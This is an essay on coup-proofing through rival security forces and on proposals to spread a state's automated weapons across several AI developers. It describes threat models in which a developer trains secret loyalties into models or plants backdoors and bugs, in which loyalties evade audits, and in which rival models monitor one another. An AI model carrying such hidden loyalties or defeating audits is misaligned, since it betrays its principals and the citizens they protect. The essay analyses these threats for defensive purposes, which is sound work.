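# Counterbalancing Automated Security Forces with AI Systems from Several Developers

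## Coups, security forces and what automation changes

A coup is an illegal attempt by people inside the state, usually in its armed forces, to seize executive power. Rulers who fear coups have long kept more than one armed force, such as a presidential guard alongside the army or a militarised police that answers to a different ministry. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. The forces have separate chains of command, so that some can resist the others. The political scientist Erica De Bruin finds that counterbalancing makes coup attempts more likely to fail. As armies and police forces hand more of their work to artificial intelligence (AI), some researchers have proposed a machine version, in which a state would buy the AI behind its drones, sensors and robots from several companies, so that no one person or company commands all of it.

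### Why plotters need other people

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup as an illegal, open attempt by soldiers or civilians within the state apparatus to remove the chief executive. Later scholars have adopted this definition. It excludes popular revolutions, mutinies over pay or food, and invasions such as Tanzania's, which drove out Idi Amin of Uganda in 1979. A coup need not involve deaths, and most attempts are bloodless. An attempt counts as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a threshold that Powell and Thyne call "somewhat arbitrary". The Soviet plotters who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 therefore failed.

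Powell and Thyne also exclude self-coups (*autogolpes*), in which a sitting ruler breaks the law to escape limits on his power, and removed 52 of them from their list of candidate cases. Other writers count self-coups as coups. This broader definition makes more sense for automated forces, because a president who already has the legal right to command drones and robots is at least as obvious a suspect as a rebellious general.

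*Coups and Regimes*, an online text, counts 491 coup attempts since 1950, about half of them successful. Plotters who fail risk prison, exile or death, so few people attempt a coup without some assurance of success, much of which has to come from people outside the plot. According to Powell and Thyne, a 1962 attempt led by Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, failed because he could not win support throughout the military.

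In his book *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh explains how soldiers choose sides in a coup. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, summarised the explanation in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath among their own countrymen and to end up on the winning side of any struggle for power, so each officer does what he expects the other officers to do. While everyone expects the army to stand by the government, anyone who moves against it correctly expects to be arrested, even if most of his colleagues privately detest the government.

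Plotters have to reverse that expectation. They seize a radio station and announce that the senior generals are with them, without exaggerating too much. They occupy a few important buildings to make the announcement look true, and when nobody contradicts them, people take the silence as further evidence. Another common tactic is to call the top commanders together, tell them that everyone in the room has already agreed, and watch whether anyone objects.

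A coup can succeed with only a minority behind it. In Davidson's example, a tenth of the military storms the buildings and intimidates the key commanders. Most of the others may prefer the old government, but each is unsure what the rest think, and asking around is dangerous. A plot therefore needs some people to drive the trucks, hold the radio station and make the arrests, and a much larger number to stand aside. Either group can ruin the attempt. A coup can also fail after the plotters take power. Davidson mentions a case in Ghana where soldiers handed power back because discontent had spread through so much of society that they could not govern.

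Refusal by soldiers and police is thus a safeguard in its own right, though an unreliable one, since about half of all coup attempts succeed. It is probably strongest in established democracies. Davidson thinks a US president who attempted a self-coup would get little help from the armed forces, because service members are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be as well. His judgement is untested, but it fits with coups being very rare in robust democracies.

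The philosopher Hannah Arendt argued half a century ago that no government has ever rested on violence alone. Even a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture, she wrote, needs secret police and a network of informers. She allowed one possible exception, robot soldiers, which might let "one man with a push button" destroy whomever he pleased (reprinted by the Hannah Arendt Center in *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics*, 2013). The first version of her essay, *Reflections on Violence* (Arendt, 1969), cited a prediction that robot soldiers would make human ones obsolete "within a very few years". That prediction was wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about forecasts in this area.

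### What changes when machines do the work

A hypothetical country has automated much of its security work. Its army flies armed drones, its border guard watches the frontier with towers that carry cameras and other sensors, and its police keep a couple of thousand riot-control robots in the capital. AI models run the drones, towers and robots. People still give the orders, repair the machines and write the reports, but there are far fewer of them than the soldiers, guards and constables they replaced.

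An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data, whereas ordinary software follows rules written by a programmer. Training adjusts a very long list of numbers, called weights, until the model does its task well. The weights largely determine how the model responds to input from its cameras or operators, so a drone loaded with different weights may pick different targets even with the same hardware. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, duplicate it or train it further.

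Several organisations are involved in getting a model to the officer who uses it. The developer trains the model and holds its weights. A vendor sells the state a finished system, and may or may not have trained the model inside it. In the example country, three vendors might sell the drones, the towers and the robots, but all three might have licensed their model from the same developer, so the government would depend on one set of weights. An integrator supplies the software that joins models, sensors, data and weapons into one command system. For example, when a tower picks up movement at the border, the software proposes sending a drone, and an officer approves the flight on a screen. The commander gives the orders at the end of the chain. Somebody also has to decide whom the machines obey. A system's principal is the person or body whose orders its makers built it to follow. For the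 riot-control robots, that could be the chief of police, the interior minister or the president, and the choice matters when two of them disagree.

Suppose the president loses an election, refuses to leave, and orders the police to clear the crowd outside parliament. With human police, a few thousand officers have to use force on people who may include their neighbours. Any of them can report sick, and a company commander who stalls for an hour gives the next one a reason to stall. With robots, the president needs only a willing minister and a handful of operators with the right credentials.

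A coup leader with automated security forces would still depend on other people. Robots need charging, spare parts and a working network, and the people who provide these can refuse. Their refusal is a weaker check than a soldier's, though, because a mechanic who services a robot does not know what orders it will receive later.

Robots with the same weights will also mostly respond to an order alike, whereas human officers each make up their own minds. Nor will the robots watch to see which side is winning, unless somebody designs them to. It is not obvious whether this helps or hinders a coup. A false radio announcement might have no effect on machines that accept only authenticated orders. But Davidson told Filan that having a tenth of the AI systems secretly loyal to a plotter would be enough for a coup if the rest defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis.

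Automated security forces can still refuse orders, but only if someone builds that ability in. Anthropic, an American developer, trains its Claude models with a text it calls a constitution. *Claude's Constitution* says that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior", but acknowledges that the behaviour might not always match it. The essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes a passage in which Anthropic wrote that, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

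A rule like that might hold where a frightened conscript would give way, but a few people at one company chose it in advance for every copy of the system. Another developer, or the same developer with a different customer, could leave the rule out, and Davidson thinks it might be entirely legal under current US law to program military robots simply to follow the commander-in-chief. A developer could also train a system to have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve someone other than its official principal.

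The last route to control is through software updates after delivery. Fielded robots need corrections, and whoever can send them new weights or settings can change which orders they carry out, perhaps overnight and without any officer's consent. A US court has already considered a version of this problem. In 2026 the Department of Defense declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to remove limits on using its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In September a federal appeals court upheld that decision by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it, although the government had abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate the version already in service.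 The court thus treated training and updates as forms of control over a customer's machines, but its ruling is not evidence that any developer has tampered with a military system.

In the example country, three small groups therefore matter more than the rank and file ever did: the people who issue orders, those who train the model, and those who can change its software.

### How far automation had gone by late November 2026

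No real country resembles the example yet, though parts of it exist. The clearest case is the Maven Smart System, which the US government owns and Palantir built. Maven combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps in one display for commanders and analysts. Officials said they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). That figure is self-reported and does not separate the AI's contribution from that of human analysts.

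Maven uses large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A BBC report from October 2026, republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, describes analysts feeding satellite and drone imagery into Claude and other models to help identify potential targets, and officials using the technology to compile one-page briefs that went up the chain of command. So for a time Anthropic was the developer, Palantir the vendor and integrator, and US officers the commanders.

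The department has since dropped Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, said in September that Maven's users already had newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. He also called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", and the department now has agreements with several developers. He said he worried that a single supplier might fall behind its competitors, but did not mention coups.

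In these accounts the language models only sort information and suggest targets, and human officers decide. One US official told Vincent that users of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general chatbot portal, could not use it to build agents, meaning programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. OpenAI says its contracts with the Pentagon forbid using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Those contracts do not cover weapons that run on other companies' models.

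The example country's drones and border machines have real counterparts, at least as individual products. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists AI-enabled military systems for 2019 to 2024, based on public information. Those in service include the Russian Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target and reportedly can find that target by itself, and the Estonian THeMIS, a ground vehicle that has seen combat in Ukraine. Several command systems on the list were also in service, including Maven and Israel's Lavender. India had demonstrated a border-defence robot. The list includes no counterpart to the example country's riot-control robots, but it covers military equipment and not police equipment.

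Private companies supply much of the underlying technology. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Code, Command, and Conflict*, observe that national security increasingly depends on the business decisions of a few technology firms, and that smaller states, which cannot afford to train advanced models themselves, can license them. A country like the one in the example would probably buy its AI systems from abroad.

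Fully automated armies and police forces are still a projection. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) makes the fullest argument that such forces would make coups easier, but it states that the danger depends on AI far more advanced than today's. If states do build such forces, can several AI systems check one another as rival guards once did?

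## How counterbalancing works among human forces

Counterbalancing against a coup requires at least one force that takes its orders from someone other than the army's generals and has enough weapons, close enough to the seat of government, to obstruct the plotters. Scholars call a force that a ruler keeps partly for this purpose a counterweight. An army and a navy that both answer to one defence minister share a chain of command, so they do not counterbalance each other. A coastguard under the transport ministry has its own chain of command but could do little against tanks outside the palace.

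### Counterbalancing and specialisation

States also split their forces for practical reasons. Dworschak (2020) calls this differentiation in *Jumping on the Bandwagon* and gives India as an example. India needs heavy mechanised units in case of war with Pakistan and light, mobile units to fight several insurgencies, so it maintains many separate forces even though its risk of a coup is low.

According to Dworschak, a government that fears a coup tends not only to divide its forces but also to promote officers for their family or ethnic ties, rotate them so that none builds a personal following, and discourage joint exercises, which could help separate forces coordinate. All this leaves the forces weaker and more resentful, whereas forces that specialise tend to have better training and equipment.

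The two arrangements also seem to have opposite effects in a popular uprising. Earlier studies by Dahl and by Lutscher found that counterbalancing made soldiers more likely to defect (leave the military and join the opposition), although Lutscher found that a moderate amount made defection less likely. Dworschak's statistical analysis finds that dividing forces by task lowers the risk of defection. He argues that soldiers abandon a government when they expect it to lose, and that forces trained to handle unrest have less reason to expect that.

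Dworschak's distinction depends on the government's intent, which is hard to observe and may not matter during a coup. In Tunisia under President Habib Bourguiba, the interior ministry ran a large armed force trained to deal with unrest, and the army stepped in only when that force could not cope. Dworschak treats this as specialisation because Bourguiba's government saw little risk of a coup. But militarised police with their own chain of command can block soldiers from reaching the palace, whatever purpose they were created for. It is more useful to ask whom a force answers to and what it could do if the army attempted a coup.

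### Parallel militaries in the Middle East

The classic description of counterbalancing is *Coup-Proofing* (1999) by James Quinlivan, an analyst at the American research organisation RAND. It examines how the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected themselves against their own armies. Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970, three of them in 1949, but when Quinlivan wrote, Hafez al-Asad had held power there for almost thirty years.

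All three regimes gave sensitive posts to people with family, ethnic or religious ties to the ruler, set up several security agencies to watch the army and one another, encouraged professional skill in the regular army, and funded these measures. Each also built what Quinlivan calls a parallel military. He argues that such a force must be large enough, loyal enough and near enough to the regime's critical points to engage disloyal troops there, though it need not match the army in size or be able to win a civil war. It should report to the ruler without going through the defence ministry. It should also carry the same heavy equipment as the army, so that any officer considering a coup has to take it into account, and its members must believe that they can face regular units.

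Counterbalancing in Saudi Arabia depends largely on whom each force recruits and where it is stationed. The Saudi National Guard draws on tribes that stood with the kingdom's founder, Ibn Saud, when some of his own warriors revolted in 1929. The regular army recruits heavily from the Hejaz, a region that Ibn Saud conquered. In the 1970s the government moved the army to new military cities near the borders and stationed most of the guard's larger units around Riyadh, between the army and the capital. By 1998 the guard had eight brigades and the army had nine.

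Iraq had a much smaller parallel force relative to its army, and its experience suggests that quality and position matter more than size. The Popular Army, a militia of the ruling Baath Party, may have reached 650,000 men during the Iran–Iraq War of the 1980s, but it had little training or heavy equipment and often collapsed when Iranian forces attacked. The Republican Guard began the war as a single enlarged brigade. In 1980, the regime sent that brigade to help capture the Iranian city of Khorramshahr but returned one unit to Baghdad to protect the leadership.

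A trusted minority can staff a guard, but it is too small to fill a large field army, which has to draw on nearly everyone. Asad's religious community, the Alawites, made up about 12% of Syria's population. Quinlivan calculates that if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, they would have supplied fewer than 14 people for every 1,000 inhabitants. A community with Iraq's age structure would need more than 70,000 members to fill a single division with 10,000 men of that age, even if every man of that age served. With a guard in place, the ruler can risk having a larger army drawn from the wider population.

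### Two explanations of why coups fail

Political scientists have offered two main explanations of how a counterweight stops a coup. One is that separate forces find it harder to coordinate a plot. Officers in the same army meet all the time without arousing suspicion, but commanders of separate forces rarely meet, so a colonel could arouse suspicion just by inviting the head of the presidential guard to a private dinner. Plotters who cannot sound out the other forces may have to announce their coup and hope for support. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) define counterbalancing in these terms, as a strategy to raise barriers to plotters' coordination.

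The other explanation is that members of a counterweight have their own reasons to resist a coup. Over time, a presidential guard or militarised police force develops interests separate from the army's. If the army takes power, its leaders have grounds to break up the force, partly because the ousted ruler could use it to stage a comeback. The plotters may promise to leave it alone, but nobody can hold them to the promise once they are in power, which political scientists call a commitment problem. The threat of demotion or dismissal gives the force's members a stake in the government's survival even if they do not much like the government.

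These explanations imply different things about who needs to be in a counterweight. If counterbalancing works by obstructing coordination, the members could be indifferent to who governs, as long as plotters find them hard to approach, but if it works through resistance, they have to care about the outcome. Whether an AI system could have that kind of reason to resist is a separate question.

A guard can also help defeat a coup by preventing the plotters from capturing the ruler. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, uses data on what happened to leaders during coups from 1950 to 2017. Coups were more likely to succeed when the plotters captured the leader, and capture was less likely where the regime had already created a presidential guard as a counterweight. This supports Quinlivan's emphasis on stationing the parallel force near the regime's critical points.

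### What a counterweight does to a coordination game

Naunihal Singh's account of how soldiers choose sides in a coup, *Seizing Power* (2014), helps explain why a small guard can matter. It draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a database of all known attempts from 1950 to 2000. Singh treats coups as coordination games, in which each officer wants to do what the others are doing. He finds that neither a battle, which the stronger side wins, nor an election, which the more popular side wins, fits the evidence well as a model of a coup.

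Singh's interviews support his argument. According to a review in War on the Rocks, most officers told him that they chose sides out of self-interest and responsibility to their soldiers, and that their political beliefs had little influence. Australian Outlook reports that Singh also found a high correlation between the seniority of the plotters and the success of the coup. Senior officers are better placed to convince others that the outcome is already settled.

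A counterweight can help prevent a coup because its members have their own incentive to resist. Without that incentive, as in a pure version of Singh's theory, they would also wait to see who was winning, and the counterweight might add little. Jerg Gutmann of the University of Hamburg, who reviewed Erica De Bruin's book on counterbalancing, wished that she had set out the costs, benefits and probabilities formally. A rough model shows how the incentive works. Suppose an officer values ending up on the winning side at 1 and on the losing side at 0, and believes that the coup will succeed with probability p. Joining is worth p to him and resisting is worth 1 − p, so he resists as long as p is below one half. Now suppose he serves in a presidential guard that he expects the plotters to disband, so joining a successful coup is worth only a quarter as much. Joining is now worth p/4, and he resists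 until p reaches 0.8.

The numbers are invented, but the example shows how the two theories fit together. A guard with something to lose holds out against rumours and broadcasts that would persuade an ordinary regiment. Officers elsewhere know this and rate the coup's chances lower, so the guard influences troops it never has to fight. When it resists openly, it also contradicts the plotters' claim that everyone already supports them. But the guard's members will give up too if they become sure enough that the coup will succeed.

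### De Bruin's test

Quinlivan chose three regimes that had survived, so his article cannot show that parallel militaries were the reason. De Bruin makes this criticism of many earlier studies, and her own work includes both successful and failed coups. De Bruin (2021) explains in *6+1 Questions* that she compiled data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years from more than 2,200 government documents, memoirs, media stories and other sources. The data cover each force's supervision, staffing, equipment and deployment, which lets her identify the forces that could act as counterweights to the army.

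De Bruin's statistical analysis of these data in *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) finds that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance, but that these rulers do not face fewer attempts. Military strength does not seem to explain the lower success rate. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of her 2020 book, De Bruin found that military strength was only weakly correlated with coup success and with counterbalancing.

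The clearest effect sizes come from an article that De Bruin wrote for *Foreign Affairs* in 2014, which Strategic Study India (2014) reposted.

| Situation | Share of coups that succeed |
|---|---|
| Average across all coups | around 40% |
| Ruler has paramilitary counterweights | De Bruin says the risk of a successful coup falls by half |
| Three or more overlapping security forces | 21% |
| Counterweights tied to the regime by ethnicity or party | 14% |

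These figures were written for general readers and predate her 2018 paper, so they are best treated as rough magnitudes. Taken at face value, they suggest that a ruler gains a lot from having a counterweight and rather little from adding more, since the rate with three or more forces is about half the average. The forces' loyalty seems to matter more than their number. But rulers who can staff a guard from their own party or ethnic group may have other advantages too, and the comparison does not separate those from the effect of loyalty.

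To find out which explanation was right, De Bruin studied sixteen coup attempts, of which twelve failed and four succeeded. They include attempts against Daniel arap Moi in Kenya, King Hassan II in Morocco and Manuel Noriega in Panama, where she finds that counterbalancing affected the outcome. Resistance by soldiers who had reason to oppose the coup was a much more prominent cause of failure than difficulty in coordinating across forces. Sixteen cases cannot establish how common each mechanism is in general, but they count against the idea that separate chains of command are enough by themselves, because the outcome of most of these attempts depended on somebody choosing to resist.

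### Why counterweights do not deter coups

De Bruin does not find that counterbalancing deters coup attempts, even if it makes them more likely to fail. She finds that creating a new security force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year. Her explanation is that officers resent a rival force taking over some of their role, and some of them act against the ruler who created it.

The type of force seems to matter. De Bruin compared Sierra Leone and Cuba, where new militarised police forces helped rulers survive, with Ghana, where President Kwame Nkrumah created a presidential guard, and Mali, where President Modibo Keita built up a popular militia. Nkrumah and Keita both fell to coups. In her wider data, the risk of a coup attempt was higher after rulers created popular militias or intelligence services, but she found no statistically significant relationship for presidential guards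 or militarised police. Nkrumah's fall is therefore weak evidence against presidential guards in particular. The success of militarised police in Sierra Leone and Cuba also seems to conflict with Quinlivan's view that a parallel force must have an army's equipment.

Whether a new counterweight is worth the risk depends on how much it increases coup attempts. Suppose a ruler faces a 10% chance of an attempt in a given year, and 40% of attempts succeed, which gives a 4% chance of losing power. If the counterweight halves the success rate, that chance falls to 2%. Creating the force would then have to more than double the chance of an attempt to leave the ruler worse off that year. The balance should improve after the first year if resentment fades. De Bruin, however, thinks counterbalancing may make regimes less secure overall, partly because it makes a coup attempt more likely to escalate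 into civil war.

Counterbalancing also weakens the state against other enemies. Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies*, argues that coup-proofing causes the most trouble when a ruler is reluctant to send the protective forces away from the capital to deal with a rebellion. De Bruin's 2014 article discusses Iraq, where Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki had divided the security forces. As the jihadist group ISIS advanced, border guards complained that the interior ministry could not supply them with food and water.

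De Bruin acknowledges a weakness in the finding on attempts. Rulers who expect a coup are more likely both to create a counterweight and to face a coup, so counterweights and coup attempts could be correlated even if the new force provoked nobody. Belkin and Schofer (2003), in *Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk*, had already argued that researchers should measure a country's underlying coup risk separately from the events that trigger coups and the measures that rulers take to avert them. When they wrote, neither Syria nor France had seen a coup for decades, but specialists would have agreed that the risk was much higher in Syria.

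A more recent paper in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* makes the weakness look more serious. In *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, Kyzym (2025) asks how dictators manage to divide their forces when the army might retaliate, and suggests that they wait for a failed coup. The paper uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes in counterbalancing after a failed coup with changes over the same period in countries without one. Failed coups led to a moderate but statistically significant increase in counterbalancing, and Kyzym illustrates the argument with Sierra Leone and Turkey. A country that has just had one coup attempt may well be at higher risk of another, so some of the attempts that follow the creation of a new force could come from the same instability that led the ruler to create it.

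### How far to trust the results

Scholars disagree partly because they use "preventing coups" to mean different things. Powell lists De Bruin's work among studies showing that coup-proofing reduces the likelihood of coups, but her result concerns successful coups, not attempts. Gutmann says his own research left him unimpressed by counterbalancing's ability to prevent coups, which he considers consistent with De Bruin's findings. He would like to see whether her result on success holds up with other measures of counterbalancing. *Rethinking Coup Risk*, which discusses sub-Saharan Africa, calls the evidence for counterbalancing "quite mixed".

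Scholars also disagree about Quinlivan's region. *The Myth of Coup-proofing* uses data on coups in the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013. It accepts that coups became less frequent, but argues that coup-proofing helped rulers stay in office longer without removing officers' general propensity to attempt coups, so the risk remained high even for rulers who lasted. Albrecht and Eibl, who study the same region, find that the best way to prevent a coup depends on who is plotting it, because senior officers and lower-ranking combat officers have different incentives and opportunities.

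Capozza's *When Coups Win* raises a more basic difficulty, which is that plotters choose when to act. On this theory, they move as soon as their prospects justify the risk of execution, so the success rate of coups would measure how much risk plotters accept, whatever defences the regime has. If this theory were complete, a counterweight would lead to fewer attempts, and those that went ahead would succeed about as often as before. De Bruin finds roughly the opposite. Her results make more sense if plotters misjudge how much resistance they will meet, which is quite possible when asking in advance is dangerous. Capozza's point is still a reason for caution about comparing success rates, since abandoned plots do not appear in the data.

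De Bruin's finding on coup success seems the most secure, and her claim that new forces provoke coups seems less so. But she says her book concerns traditional military coups in countries with weaker norms against them than the United States, and does not cover self-coups. A presidential guard that a ruler picked for its loyalty and that reports directly to him would more likely help him with a self-coup than stop him. Protecting the public from a ruler would require at least one armed force that took its orders from someone else.

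## The proposal to divide automated forces among developers

A state that replaces soldiers with machines could try to recreate counterbalancing by buying the machines from several developers. The fullest proposal of this kind appears in *AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. In an appendix of possible rules for military AI, they call for a "balance of production", in which the state buys autonomous weapons from enough providers that, if one had tampered with its products, those weapons would be too few to carry out a coup.

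They add that using several vendors is not enough if all of them build with one developer's AI, since that developer could then subvert every weapon. They therefore want several developers to supply both the AI that pilots the weapons and the AI that helps design them. In the example country, the three vendors might each train their own piloting model but write their software with the same leading developer's AI, because they could not compete without it. That AI could pass a hidden loyalty on to the piloting models or leave a backdoor, a concealed way for someone to take control later. It could also plant deliberate bugs, which would suit a plotter if the military inspected finished weapons more closely than the tools that produced them.

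Davidson and his co-authors treat these rules as preliminary and admit to "significant uncertainty" about which would work best.

### Secret loyalty

The proposal is mainly meant to counter the threat of secret loyalty. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, an AI system could secretly serve a hostile state or an executive at an AI company, among others. A secretly loyal drone might fly ordinary patrols for years and then obey an order from outside the chain of command.

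In Forethought's main scenario, the tampering starts inside a developer. A chief executive has replaced most of his staff with AI systems that obey him, and he tells them to make the next model secretly loyal to him, which no other human has to know about. That model helps train the same loyalty into its successor, and after several generations it reaches the weapons. The military may test the weapons carefully before buying them, but by then the developer's systems could have put a lot of effort into making sure they pass. Outside auditors may have no access to the training data. If the developer is far ahead of its competitors, it may also be the only organisation with the expertise to check its own work.

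The report described the methods then available for training models to deceive as basic and their results as easy to discover. The evidence has since become somewhat more worrying. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, researchers can already train proof-of-concept loyalties into open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and these loyalties go undetected in black-box audits, in which testers see only a model's inputs and outputs. The paper also mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Neither finding involves a weapon, and the second does not show that anyone planted the behavior to gain power.

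Davidson himself doubts that a secret loyalty would easily spread to a whole army. He told Filan that he expects hundreds of specialised AI systems to run hundreds of kinds of equipment, rather than a general-purpose model controlling every robot and drone directly. A plotter's model would have to keep all of this under hidden control while contractors and military security staff looked for flaws, which he thinks might turn out to be impossible. A company plotter also runs a risk that a president does not, because anyone who has kept a copy of the weights could discover the loyalty years later with a better test.

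A second developer helps if a secret loyalty gets past audits and security. If the two companies trained their models separately, evidence that one model is secretly loyal gives little reason to suspect the other. Davidson thinks two developers would provide much of the benefit of having several. Their models could audit each other for secret loyalties, and the military could field both. One company's model might even control a robot that the other's could shut down.

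Forethought's report similarly claims that in high-stakes settings, rival developers' systems could monitor each other and limit the harm from one developer's secretly loyal systems. This depends on the developers having similar capabilities, since a much weaker model might not notice what a stronger one was hiding. It also depends on having rival developers, which a single national AI project would rule out.

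Dividing the forces could also discourage plotters. Davidson and his co-authors suspect that many potential plotters are opportunists who would act only if they had a clear chance of success, and an executive whose models run a fifth of the army is less likely to have one. When Filan suggested that a company planning a coup would want to spread its AI faster than its competitors spread theirs, Davidson agreed, because success would look much less certain if another company controlled half the military. A developer's sudden push for more military contracts would therefore deserve scrutiny, although most ambitious companies want more contracts anyway.

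### Which threats it stops

The report lists the rule against a single provider as a remedy only for secret loyalties, and proposes other remedies for other routes to a coup. The table compares three of these routes.

| Threat | How the plotter gains control | Does buying from several developers stop it? | Remedy that Forethought proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's insider | Trains a secret loyalty into the model | Yes, if the developer's share is small enough and enough of the other forces resist | Several developers, plus audits for secret loyalties |
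| A hacker | Exploits flaws in systems already in the field | Partly, if the systems do not share the same flaws | Using powerful AI to find and fix flaws before wide deployment |
| The lawful commander | Gives orders that the machines accept as valid | No | Spreading control over several officials and training systems to refuse unlawful orders |

The proposal's most serious gap is that it does not protect against the lawful commander. Davidson points out that a head of state doesn't need secret loyalties, since he can openly demand the machines' obedience. The head of state could write that requirement into every vendor's contract. If he then ordered the machines to clear the crowd outside parliament, robots from three honest developers would all obey. Using several vendors would protect him from the developers, but only dividing command among several people would protect others from him.

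Using several developers protects against hackers to the extent that a flaw in one company's software gives no access to another's. But Davidson and his co-authors warn that most military systems could share vulnerabilities if one developer's AI designed them in a hurry. An attacker with far better hacking tools than everyone else might also find flaws in many different systems at once. He could disable some and use the rest, so he would not need to seize them all.

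The report also describes a plotter who secretly builds his own automated weapons. The state's choice of vendors does not affect whether he can build them, though it may affect how reliably the state's forces oppose him.

Two companion measures in the appendix would limit the damage from a subverted system. One is a remote off-switch for autonomous weapons, controlled by humans and hard-coded so that it does not depend on how a neural network behaves. The switch could stop a subverted fifth of the army without a fight, but a plotter who controlled the switch for the other four-fifths could disable the forces opposing him just as easily.

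The other measure, which the paper describes as more speculative, is a ban on automated weapons firing on a country's own citizens. Fully autonomous weapons could operate abroad, but at home they could act only against foreign invaders or other AI systems, and only a human army could respond to an armed uprising by people. The exception for AI systems matters for counterbalancing because it would let one developer's drones fight another's subverted drones on home soil. The ban would not restrain a secretly loyal model, which could ignore it. It might do more to restrain a lawful commander, as long as he could not make the vendors remove it.

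### Later proposals

Some later proposals concentrate on the commander. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, written after the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, suggests limiting how much autonomous force any one person can command, requiring several people to authorise its use, and geofencing, which confines a weapon to a set area. Its ideas for autonomous weapons do not include requiring several developers. The article notes that a perfectly aligned AI would still be catastrophic if it loyally served someone staging a coup. It also points out that the only American rules on autonomous weapons are in a Defense Department directive, which the department could rescind at any time. The department could rescind a rule on vendor diversity just as easily if the rule existed only as department policy.

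The same article acknowledges that safeguards may slow the adoption of military AI, and that protecting democracy is of little use if the democracy loses to a foreign competitor. This objection also applies to buying from several developers, particularly when one developer's models are clearly better than the rest.

Other researchers have kept the idea of dividing purchases. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* advises governments to buy AI from a range of vendors and to obtain their evaluation tools independently of the systems being evaluated. The simplest version of the proposal omits the second measure, so a government could buy models from three developers and then test all of them with software from one. Forethought's caveat about vendors that share a developer still applies to the advice on vendors.

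*AI Integrity*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, concentrates on keeping loyalties out of models. It proposes four policies: government-led exercises in which teams try to poison frontier models, voluntary security standards, a centre for sharing information about threats, and new research programmes on detecting subversion. These would complement vendor diversity, which takes effect only after such defences have failed.

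Dividing purchases among several developers might also give some protection against misalignment, in which an AI system pursues objectives its makers did not intend. It could do so if the developers' models did not all acquire the same unintended objective. CNAS (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, discusses misalignment in military AI alongside deliberate compromise. The two risks are distinct, but many of the same tools help with both.

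### How much of the force must resist

"Enough providers" can be made more precise with a simple model. Let s be the share of the state's total armed strength that a plotter has subverted, and let r be the fraction of the remaining strength that resists him. The rest of the force stands aside. The plotter has s and his opponents have r(1 − s), so they outmatch him only if

r > s/(1 − s).

If he has subverted 20% of the force, just over a quarter of the rest has to resist. If he has subverted a third, just over half of the rest has to. At 50%, all of the rest would have to resist just to produce a tie.

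The formula reconciles Davidson's claim that a secretly loyal 10% could be enough for a coup with his remark that a plotter with a third of the military would be outgunned by a united two-thirds. In the 10% case everyone else is passive, so r is zero and a plotter with any share of the forces wins. If 12% of the other systems resisted, they would outmatch the plotter's 10%.

Now suppose that three vendors supply 50%, 30% and 20% of a country's automated forces, and that each uses a different developer's AI.

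| Whose AI is subverted | Share of the force | How much of the rest must resist | Could one other vendor's forces outmatch it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | 50% | All of it, for a tie | No |
| Vendor B | 30% | More than 43% | A's could, C's could not |
| Vendor C | 20% | More than 25% | Either A's or B's could |

This country has three vendors but is not adequately protected against a plot inside vendor A's developer. Its position is worse if two vendors share a developer. If B and C share one, that developer also controls 50%. If A and C share one, it controls 70%, which the remaining 30% could not match even if all of it resisted. A procurement office should therefore count shares by developer and keep each well below half.

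Equal shares would be safer, and a fourth or fifth developer would add more safety than the average share suggests. If one of three equal developers is subverted, both of the others have to resist, because either alone would only tie. With four developers, the forces of one honest developer can stay passive, and with five, those of two can.

The model assumes that strength is proportional to share, that the same proportions hold everywhere, that the resisting forces fight together, and that nobody outside the subverted share joins the plot. A real plotter would try to break these assumptions. If vendor C's 20% included 2,000 of the 2,500 armed machines in the capital, the plotter would hold 80% of the strength there until reinforcements arrived. He could also hack or switch off some of the other systems, which lowers r. General-purpose robots also complicate the count, since Davidson and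 his co-authors think that any robots a plotter could quickly turn into weapons need similar safeguards. Any remaining human troops would add to the forces that could resist.

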